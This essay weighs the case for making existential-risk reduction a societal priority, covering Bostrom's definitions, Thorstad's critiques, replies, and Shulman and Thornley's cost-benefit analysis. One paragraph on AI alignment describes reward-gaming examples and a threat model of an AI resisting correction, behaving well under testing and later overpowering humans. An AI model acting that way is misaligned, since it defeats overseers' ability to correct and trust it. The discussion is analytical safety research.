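# Existential Risk Reduction as a Priority for Whole Societies: The Arguments For and Against

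## What it means to make existential risk a priority for whole societies

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of some other outcome that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and very capable artificial intelligence (AI) are among the most discussed sources. Since the early 2000s, a small academic field called existential risk studies has worked on such threats. Some philosophers, scientists and officials also hold the priority claim, which is that reducing existential risk should be an aim of whole societies, backed by law, money and public attention. The arguments for and against this claim depend heavily on what "existential risk" and "priority" mean, and people often use these terms differently.

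### Definitions

Discussions usually start from the definition that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

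Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The most obvious is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach "technological maturity", by which Bostrom means productivity and control over nature close to the highest attainable level. This could happen if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity but irreversibly wastes most of what it could have done with it. His example is a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, where nobody is left to enjoy the wealth. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

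In this definition, "humanity" covers any intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by some altered successor need not be a catastrophe, and a permanent bar on such changes might be one. Bostrom also concedes that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on value judgements. Whether a species has died out is a question of fact, but calling a future "flawed" requires some view of what a good future would be. This is a bigger problem for a parliament than for a philosopher, because a parliament that adopted the definition would be writing such a view into law. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whose critique appears in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), call the outlook behind the definition elitist.

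Many people use "existential risk" to mean only extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, contrasts this usage with a broader one and cites a research centre that defined an existential risk as a threat to the existence of the whole species.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity but from which recovery may be possible. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths, while American law gives no number. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classed even a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as "endurable" rather than existential, because humanity could eventually recover. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord likewise excludes new dark ages from his subject. Ord (2020), in *The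 Precipice*, gives nuclear war about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the same period at about 5 per cent, a figure Shulman and Thornley quote. On these estimates, humanity would eventually recover from most such wars.

### From the atomic scientists to the statute book

People have told stories about the end of the world since the earliest records, though in most of them somebody survives, on Earth or in an afterlife. The idea that humans could wipe themselves out for good gained wide scientific attention only after the Second World War.

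Some of the worried scientists had worked in Chicago on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, trace two organisations to them and their colleagues. The Federation of Atomic Scientists set up in Washington, near the officials its members hoped to influence. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* stayed in Chicago and addressed the public, because its founders thought public pressure made politicians act responsibly. In 1947 the magazine put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, with midnight representing catastrophe and the hands set at seven minutes to midnight. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the editor moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. In 1953, after both powers had exploded hydrogen bombs, the clock stood at two minutes to midnight.

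In 1955 Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and other prominent figures warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists from both sides of the Cold War in contact and helped prepare the way for several arms-control treaties.

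These campaigns were about one kind of weapon. Bostrom's 2002 paper grouped together everything that could end humanity, from nuclear war and asteroids to engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines and a badly programmed superintelligence. He did so because societies have learned to handle floods, epidemics and car crashes by trial and error, which is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. He also complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk.

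SJ Beard and Emile Torres, in their chapter of the Beard and Hobson anthology, date the start of the academic field to that paper. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (it has since closed). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge followed in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The early researchers were largely transhumanists, who hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good they can, then brought money and many recruits. More recently, scholars of disasters, the environment and public policy have joined. They are more interested in how global systems fail and less in the ethics of the far future, so concern about existential risk is no longer tied to one philosophy.

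Governments took up the vocabulary in the 2020s. A 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General described acting on existential risk as an "ethical imperative", according to *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge*, a 2023 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In December 2022 the United States defined the terms in law. In the U.S. Code, "existential risk" means only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This leaves out lost potential, the other half of Bostrom's definition, so officials do not have to decide what a desirable future is. The Code separately defines "global catastrophic risk", which covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) also kept the two separate in an assessment by RAND, a research organisation, for the Department of Homeland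 Security. The Federation of American Scientists, the Washington body of the 1940s under a new name, had welcomed the bill behind the law as a first step towards a national preparedness plan in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*.

### Four meanings of "priority"

*Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (Bostrom, 2011) was an earlier version of Bostrom's 2013 paper, with almost the same abstract. The 2013 title replaced "most important task" with "global priority", which is a weaker claim because a priority can be one of several. The word "priority" covers at least four claims, and it helps to name each.

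The research claim, the least demanding of the four, is that existential risk deserves more study than it gets. Bostrom made it in 2002 and again in 2013, when he also warned that new funding might go to minor risks that are easy to study within established disciplines.

The policy claim is that governments should spend money and pass laws to reduce existential risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this claim. Bostrom also makes it in his 2002 paper, where he calls for an international framework to share the costs and for more spending on asteroid tracking and epidemic control. Ord wants institutions that will guard against existential catastrophes for as long as humanity lasts. The national proposals in the Lowy Institute article are more modest. They include a parliamentary commissioner for New Zealand and a single risk assessment for Australia that would combine work departments now do separately.

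The public claim is that citizens should treat survival as a common cause. The founders of the *Bulletin* believed this from the start. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points to the anti-nuclear and environmental movements and calls for a similar movement to protect civilisation in general. Beard and Bronson think that grassroots campaigns, and even civil disobedience, may be essential. The Lowy Institute's phrase "whole-of-society" combines the public claim with the policy claim, since it means that governments set the direction and provide the narrative, and universities, business and civil society join the effort.

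Some advocates of reducing existential risk rank survival above other aims. 80,000 Hours says outright that "our first priority should be to survive", since a civilisation that lasts can still solve its other problems. Ord comes close to this view when he calls safeguarding humanity's future "the defining challenge of our time". Bostrom is more guarded. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration" when people act out of "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and proposed maxipok, a rule of thumb that says to maximise the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He allowed that there are other moral ends. His argument ranks causes for an altruist thinking about humanity as a whole, and a further argument is needed to show that a finance ministry, which has duties to particular people, should rank them the same way.

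Shulman and Thornley favour much more public spending on these risks but reject the ranking claim as a basis for government policy. They argue that if the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government ought to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not tolerate that, and many people do not accept the premise. These objections do not affect the policy claim, which Shulman and Thornley can defend using only the cost-benefit tests that governments already apply to transport and pollution rules, and only the interests of people alive today.

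The policy claim fails if the risks are negligible, or if the proposed measures do not reduce them or cost more than they are worth. These doubts do not refute the research claim and may even strengthen it, because uncertainty about a grave danger is a reason to study it. Someone can also accept the ranking claim but hesitate over the policy claim. Bostrom himself thought that clumsy attempts at foresight by imperfect institutions could easily raise existential risk overall. Conversely, governments may spend too little on survival even if it should not trump everything else, so the ranking and policy claims need separate arguments.

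### Three risks and the measures proposed

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend, even when the systems are very capable. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards higher scores, but the score only roughly measures what they want. Shulman and Thornley collect examples of systems doing something other than what was intended. One program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Another learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, and still ran to the right when researchers moved the coin. The fear is that a far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would treat human attempts to correct it as obstacles, behave well during testing, and stop behaving well once AI systems together could defeat any human response. Another worry is that a small group could use such a system to gain control of the world. In 2023,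 AI experts and industry leaders listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They also want work on rules and institutions for AI development, since companies and states in a race have reasons to cut corners.

Biosecurity covers measures against the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous pathogens and against the pandemics that could follow. The worst case is a pathogen that someone has altered to spread easily and kill most of the people it infects. In 2002, Bostrom pointed to an accident in Australia in which researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus for pest control made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Pathogens have also escaped from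 laboratories, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the technology and expertise. More people have that expertise now. Proposals include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, stricter laboratory safety, and monitoring waste water for genetic traces of a new agent. Another is to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans such weapons and had four employees when the Lowy Institute's article appeared.

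Nuclear de-escalation means lowering the chance that a nuclear war starts or that a small one grows. Blast and radiation would kill many people, but hunger might kill more, because smoke from burning cities could linger for years, cool the planet and ruin most crops. Scientists disagree about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be. Shulman thinks it less likely than some do, but still expects a war between the United States and Russia to kill billions. Whether such a war would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom did not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk. Part of the danger comes from error and haste, because several countries keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. Ord would take American land-based missiles off that alert and give international inspectors more capacity. Other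 proposals would keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons and step up diplomacy with Russia and China. Shulman and Thornley admit that experts disagree about how such steps would affect the risk.

### Two questions

Two questions run through the debate. The first is whether the priority claim is true, in whichever of its four senses, which depends on how large the risks are, how much would be lost if the worst happened, and whether a society can do anything that would help without giving up too much. The second is whether it does good to frame policy as a matter of human survival. The answers can differ, because talk of a real danger may still lead a government to act badly. Bostrom, who argued for the priority, warned in the same paper that "speculative risk-mongering" could serve to excuse aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and the loss of civil liberties. Policy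 can also do good when the feared disaster never happens. If nobody ever releases an engineered plague, the vaccines and waste-water monitoring that people built for fear of one will still be useful in an ordinary epidemic.

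## The argument from future generations

The best-known moral case for the priority claim concerns people who do not exist yet. It usually begins with a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 and that Bostrom quotes. Parfit imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

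A war that killed 99% of today's eight billion or so people would kill about 7.9 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between these two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could continue human history. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

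### Bostrom's argument in steps

Bostrom put numbers on the comparison. His argument runs as follows.

1. A person's life usually has significant positive value, and values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. The value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it, or on whether that person already exists.
3. Without an existential catastrophe, at least 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) could still live on Earth.
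4. An existential catastrophe would therefore destroy at least the value of 10¹⁶ lives.
5. A chance of preventing a loss is worth the size of the loss multiplied by the chance. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is thus worth at least 10⁸ lives, which is a hundred million.
6. Ordinary good works cannot match this, so anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humankind should give great weight to existential risk.

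The figure in the third step assumes a population of one billion for a billion years. Bostrom regards it as conservative, because it leaves out space. He estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, his lower bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Suppose that last figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's paper gives 10²⁰, which understates his own case.)

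These sums lead to Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. Nobody can remove existential risk entirely, so the worst result of every action includes extinction, and under maximin everyone should enjoy the present as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok also has a strange consequence. Bostrom suggests that if someone saved a billion lives, the effect on total existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives. Conclusions like this lead critics to object that acting on the argument would demand too much of democracies.

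Bostrom describes his first two steps as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories, and he does not try to show that those theories are correct. Some critics object to building a whole field on one value system. The most detailed criticism is of his calculations, with his values taken as given.

### What a safer century is worth

David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, begins *High risk, low reward* with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk, *r*, that humanity dies out. The chance of getting through the next *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, and adding up the value of all future centuries, each weighted by the chance of reaching its end, gives

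*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of the future after it. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk.

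With *r* at 20 per cent and *f* at 10 per cent, risk this century falls from 20 to 18 per cent. Multiplying the two extra percentage points of survival by a future worth five centuries gives a gain of 0.1 century. If the risk starts at 2 per cent, the same proportional cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but the future it protects is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1 century. Many advocates argue for priority by pointing to how high the risk is, but in this model the level of risk doesn't affect the value of a given proportional cut.

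A high estimate of existential risk can even weaken the case for reducing it. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point, rather than by a tenth of its level, gains 0.05 century of value when the risk is 20 per cent per century and 0.5 when it is 2 per cent. Higher risk also reduces the gain if later centuries are worth more. If a century's value rises with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 4.5 present-day centuries at 20 per cent risk and almost 50,000 at 0.2 per cent. Without such growth, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which no institution could promise, gains only five-ninths of a century at 20 per cent risk.

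### The time of perils

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. The "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries instead of five. Cutting this century's risk by the same two percentage points now gains 200 centuries, 2,000 times as much as before.

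More generally, let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, and let *S* be the value of a future at the low level of risk. The gain from cutting this century's risk is then

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*.

The first part never exceeds *fv*. The second part can be huge, but it shrinks quickly as *N* grows, because humanity must also survive all the other dangerous centuries. The table gives the gain, in present-day centuries, from a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk.

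| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad draws a parallel with one person's risk of death. Someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

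The argument therefore needs a reason to expect a short period of danger followed by a steep fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that growing wisdom will bring about that fall. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail, and he examines one example, greater unity among nations. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people came to care about everyone, not only its own citizens, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to protect humanity, but the 200-century result requires risk to fall 2,000-fold.

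Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of 1 in 6. An engineered pathogen could travel to Mars with the colonists, and an AI system that had taken control of the Earth would probably extend its control to other planets.

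The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has the most developed argument. In his model, risk equals δ*C*^ε*H*^−β, where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and the Greek letters are constants. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They therefore move workers and research into safety, and under suitable conditions the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts it because he thinks the feared risks come more from technology than from consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, equipment that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources well, which advocates of the priority claim deny.

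Many of Thorstad's opponents rely on the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. He sets this aside as too large for the paper.

### Three further mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same scrutiny to particular estimates. He first objects to using cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe over a long period. Bostrom's seemingly tiny cut of 10⁻⁸ amounts to a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all ten million centuries of the Earth's remaining habitable life. To have even that chance, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million in every century, some 100,000 times lower than the usual estimates for this century. People alive now have some influence over the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but very little over the risk in later ones.

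The second mistake is to ignore background risk. Preventing an engineered plague saves the long future only if nothing else destroys it. Thorstad adjusts a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological existential risk by 1 per cent. They assumed that, without a biological catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. In their most favourable case, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. If total existential risk is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending also lowers risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

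That comparison matters more to a donor than to a state. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so $250 would still be good value. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other two methods give much lower estimates of the biological risk, and after both corrections their best cases cost about $35,000 and $60,000 per year of life. For a finance ministry, whether the spending is worthwhile depends more on how likely an extinction-level plague is than on the length of the future.

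The third mistake Thorstad identifies is assuming that people will fill whatever space they have. The average woman worldwide had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 today, and in most rich countries the figure has been below two for decades. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, far fewer than the 5 × 10¹⁶ that William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading longtermist, uses.

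This projection could undermine Parfit's comparison. If a war killed 99 per cent of humanity and the survivors also had too few children to replace themselves, the war would prevent about 99 per cent of future births. The difference between peace and this war would then be greater than the difference between this war and one that killed everyone, which is what Parfit said most people believe. But the survivors might have larger families in a poorer world.

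The difficulty remains even if humanity settles space. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, compared spending a million dollars on reducing extinction risk with buying 10,000 years of healthy life today. If humanity later spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing extinction risk is the better choice as long as that risk stays below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad instead supposes that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends settlers onwards, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15 per cent.

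### The replies

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a blog post from December 2025, replies to the second paper. It accepts that Thorstad's points reduce the value of preventing extinction, but denies that they reduce it by enough to defeat the argument. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk and, if it could, a 10 per cent chance that after escaping one threat it would get there before another destroyed it. Together these divide the value by 100. Even after that division, if Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives has a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, cutting extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰ adds 10²⁶ lives in expectation. The post applies the same reasoning to fertility, where a 1 per cent chance that people do fill the available space divides the result by only another 100.

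The blogger adds that future technology might create infinitely many happy minds, which would make the expected value infinite. But as a commenter on the post noted, the same slim chance of infinite value remains whatever anyone does, so every option has infinite expected value, and comparing expected values gives no reason to choose one over another.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* offers another reply, disputing the assumption that the yearly risk of extinction is constant. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which implies less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The essay calls that far too low. War and asteroids threaten humanity for as long as it is exposed to them, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity has to survive only once. The essay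 puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, and acknowledges that this is a personal judgement.

In the discussion of *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt referred critics to Carl Shulman's case for expecting lasting safety. Shulman expects cheap detection and sterilisation to defeat engineered diseases, and well-aligned AI to block misaligned AI and enforce treaties indefinitely. On population, Greenblatt observed that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no group clearly opposes them. He also expects low fertility to end eventually, because people who want large families will leave more descendants. Thorstad had already considered this last point, noting that fertility is falling fast even in the groups where it is highest, and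 that children often do not share their parents' wish for many children.

Thorstad answered some of these critics on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He objects to what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which a defender gives an unlikely claim a modest probability without new evidence and relies on the size of the stakes to make the expected value large. To show how easily such claims can be invented, he imagines a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils, in the form that yields enormous values, combines the claims that risk is now 10 to 20 per cent per century, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will stay down for a million years or longer. Thorstad sees no reason to start such a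 combination at 1 per cent. He adds that each use of the gambit removes some zeros from the estimated value, and that defenders use it repeatedly.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticised, replied in the comments. Thorstad's first paper had called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive. Chappell argued that an inconclusive case is enough, because even a 1 per cent chance of very high stakes makes the expected stakes high. He also denied that his own starting assumptions needed more defence than Thorstad's.

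Thorstad's own formula shows roughly how much depends on this probability. Let *p* be the chance that risk drops from 20 to 0.01 per cent after this century, and assume that otherwise it stays at 20 per cent. Cutting risk by 10 per cent now is then worth about 200*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) centuries. If *p* is 10 per cent, that is about 20 centuries. If *p* is 1 per cent, it is about two, still twenty times the 0.1 centuries it would be worth if risk were certain to stay at 20 per cent. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, it is 0.12, and the time of perils hypothesis hardly matters. Chappell is right that doubt about the hypothesis does not cancel its effect. But a value of *p* needs an argument, and so far both sides have mostly reported what seems plausible to them.

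Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk strengthens the advocates' case less than it may seem to. Someone who is unsure whether the risk is 20 per cent or 0.01 per cent in every century should expect a long future, but nearly all of that expected length comes from the possibility that the risk is 0.01 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent adds 0.1 century to the expected future in either case. The gain is large only if risk is high now and much lower later.

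### Whether creating people matters, and what kind of future they get

Someone can accept every calculation above and still reject the argument at its second step. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they lose nothing. On this view, which philosophers call neutrality, people have reason to make existing lives go well but no reason to create happy lives for their own sake. Thorstad, citing Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, thinks neutrality might prevail even against astronomical numbers. It would, because if creating one happy life has zero value in itself, creating 10⁵² of them does too.

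Neutrality is hard to state consistently. Suppose that adding a person with a fairly good life makes the world neither better nor worse, and that adding the same person with an excellent life does not either. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", the two outcomes must be equally good, yet the one with the excellent life is plainly better. Many people also believe it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but misery, so defenders of neutrality have to explain why misery is a reason against creating someone when happiness is not a reason for it. Philosophers have proposed answers to both problems but do not agree on which are right.

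Someone can be neutral about creating new people and still care about preventing extinction, as Frick does. He argues that humanity itself has value and that people should respond by sustaining it, much as they preserve a great work of art, regardless of how many lives result. Others point out that extinction would leave projects unfinished and end every nation, culture and family. Such reasons support Parfit's judgement that extinction is especially bad, but they don't establish how much survival matters compared with other goods, so they cannot show that it outweighs everything else.

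A different objection comes from within longtermism. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and the future that follows will probably achieve only 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible one, the expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent. Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80 per cent, would raise it to 80 per cent. On these illustrative numbers, the second improvement adds 36 times as much value as the first.

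MacAskill thinks a low figure for quality is realistic because a rich and peaceful society could still lose most of its potential value through one serious moral error, for instance in how it treats digital minds. Bostrom's definition covers part of this worry, since it counts a drastically and permanently flawed future as an existential catastrophe. But maxipok only separates catastrophes from acceptable outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer an excellent future to a mediocre one.

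The factor of 36 measures how much there is to gain, but not how hard it would be to achieve. People can often tell whether a vaccine works, but they disagree about what would make the distant future better, and trying to fix its values now could entrench a mistake. Survival at least leaves later generations free to correct course. Thorstad's models also apply here, because if extinction risk stays high, an improvement in the long-term future will not last long either. MacAskill's case is strongest if decisions made this century, above all those about powerful AI, will shape institutions for a very long time.

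### If one of the premises fails

Someone who sees no value in creating people can still object to the deaths of everyone alive and the destruction of what they care about. They also have reason to prevent catastrophes that leave survivors, because there will be people who suffer the consequences. Someone who thinks distant people matter less than present ones has similar reasons. On that view, children and grandchildren keep most of their weight, but the astronomical numbers of people who might live in the far future add little to the case.

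Some people refuse to let tiny chances of enormous gains decide what they do. Proposed cut-offs, below which a probability is ignored, range from about 1 in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet) to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (Bradley Monton). These cut-offs are a bigger problem for a donor whose gift changes the risk by 10⁻²⁰ than for a government whose programme might change it by a thousandth. According to Reflective Altruism, even a government's best case can fall below them once it depends on a long chain of doubtful claims.

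Without the assumption of a time of perils, the gain from a 10 per cent cut in risk falls back to 0.1 century. With ten billion people alive, a century contains a trillion years of life, so 0.1 century contains 100 billion. The best health charities add a year of life for $100, and at that rate the cut would be worth $10 trillion. That might justify heavy public spending, if anyone could show that the spending would lower the risk by that much, but it does not establish that survival outranks every other cause. *High risk, low reward* also allows that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and its models do little to weaken the case for those measures.

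## The argument from people alive today, and the risk estimates behind it

Shulman and Thornley avoid the dispute over future generations by applying the US government's standard cost-benefit test for safety rules to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Their argument depends on how likely these disasters are and how far a government could reduce the risk, rather than on an astronomical number of future lives.

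### The calculation for the United States

The test is cost-benefit analysis, in which officials compare the money value of a policy's expected benefits with its cost. To include deaths, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying. Economists either ask people or look at what they do, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

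Shulman and Thornley's calculation runs as follows.

1. A package of measures against the three risks would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. (The items they list add up to $319.6 billion.)
2. The package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
3. On their threshold of 5 billion deaths, a global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, since the world will have fewer than 9 billion until 2035. If Americans face the same odds as everyone else, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
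4. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
5. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. Officials count future benefits for less than immediate ones. If the government pays the whole cost now, gets the benefit only after ten years, and discounts it by 7 per cent a year, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.

The package passes, since $646 billion is more than $400 billion. The figure of about 180,000 lives saved "in expectation" is a probability-weighted average of two very different outcomes. On these figures, the package has a 999 in 1,000 chance of preventing no global catastrophe and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving more than 180 million Americans.

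Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of a life and the highest discount rate that federal guidance asks agencies to try. They think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1. The table shows how the results change with the assumptions. The last column gives the smallest cut in risk that would cover the $400 billion.

| Assumptions | Value of the benefit | Benefit ÷ cost | Break-even cut (percentage points) |
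|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, $7 million a life, 7% discounting | $646 billion | 1.6 | 0.062 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 | 0.077 |
| 0.5-point cut, $7 million a life, 7% discounting | $3.2 trillion | 8 | 0.062 |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million a life, 3% discounting | $8.05 trillion | 20 | 0.025 |

Shulman and Thornley describe the ratio in the third case only as "over 5". They also leave out several benefits. The same measures would prevent some smaller disasters and would protect people in other countries. Some agencies have recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is worse, and one could say the same of starving in a nuclear winter.

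The case is weaker by the standards of medicine. American health analysts often cite a spending limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life that a treatment adds. Shulman and Thornley consider that figure out of date and use $100,000, which makes the 0.1-point cut worth $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, it would be worth about half the cost.

### How large a cut the package needs

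The size of the reduction in risk matters more than any other input, and it has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with what people know today, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They do not estimate what each measure would achieve.

On the cautious figures, the package pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.06 percentage points. How hard that is depends on how large the risk is. Shulman and Thornley put it at 1.85 per cent a decade, in which case the package has to remove only about 3 per cent of the risk. If the true risk is 0.1 per cent a decade, it has to remove 62 per cent. Their preferred cut of 0.5 points would be about a quarter of the risk they estimate, but it is impossible if the whole risk is only 0.1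 per cent.

The money is also spread very unevenly. Of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion would go on pandemics, including $122 billion for a network that looks for new pathogens in American waste water and waterways. AI research and nuclear measures would get up to $10 billion each. On the cautious figures, the AI spending would break even if it lowered the decade's risk by 0.0015 points. The pandemic spending would have to lower it by about 0.046. If Ord is right that engineered pandemics pose a 3 per cent existential risk over the century, that is about 15 per cent of the risk from them in a decade. (The share would be smaller if one also counted pandemics that kill billions but allow recovery.)

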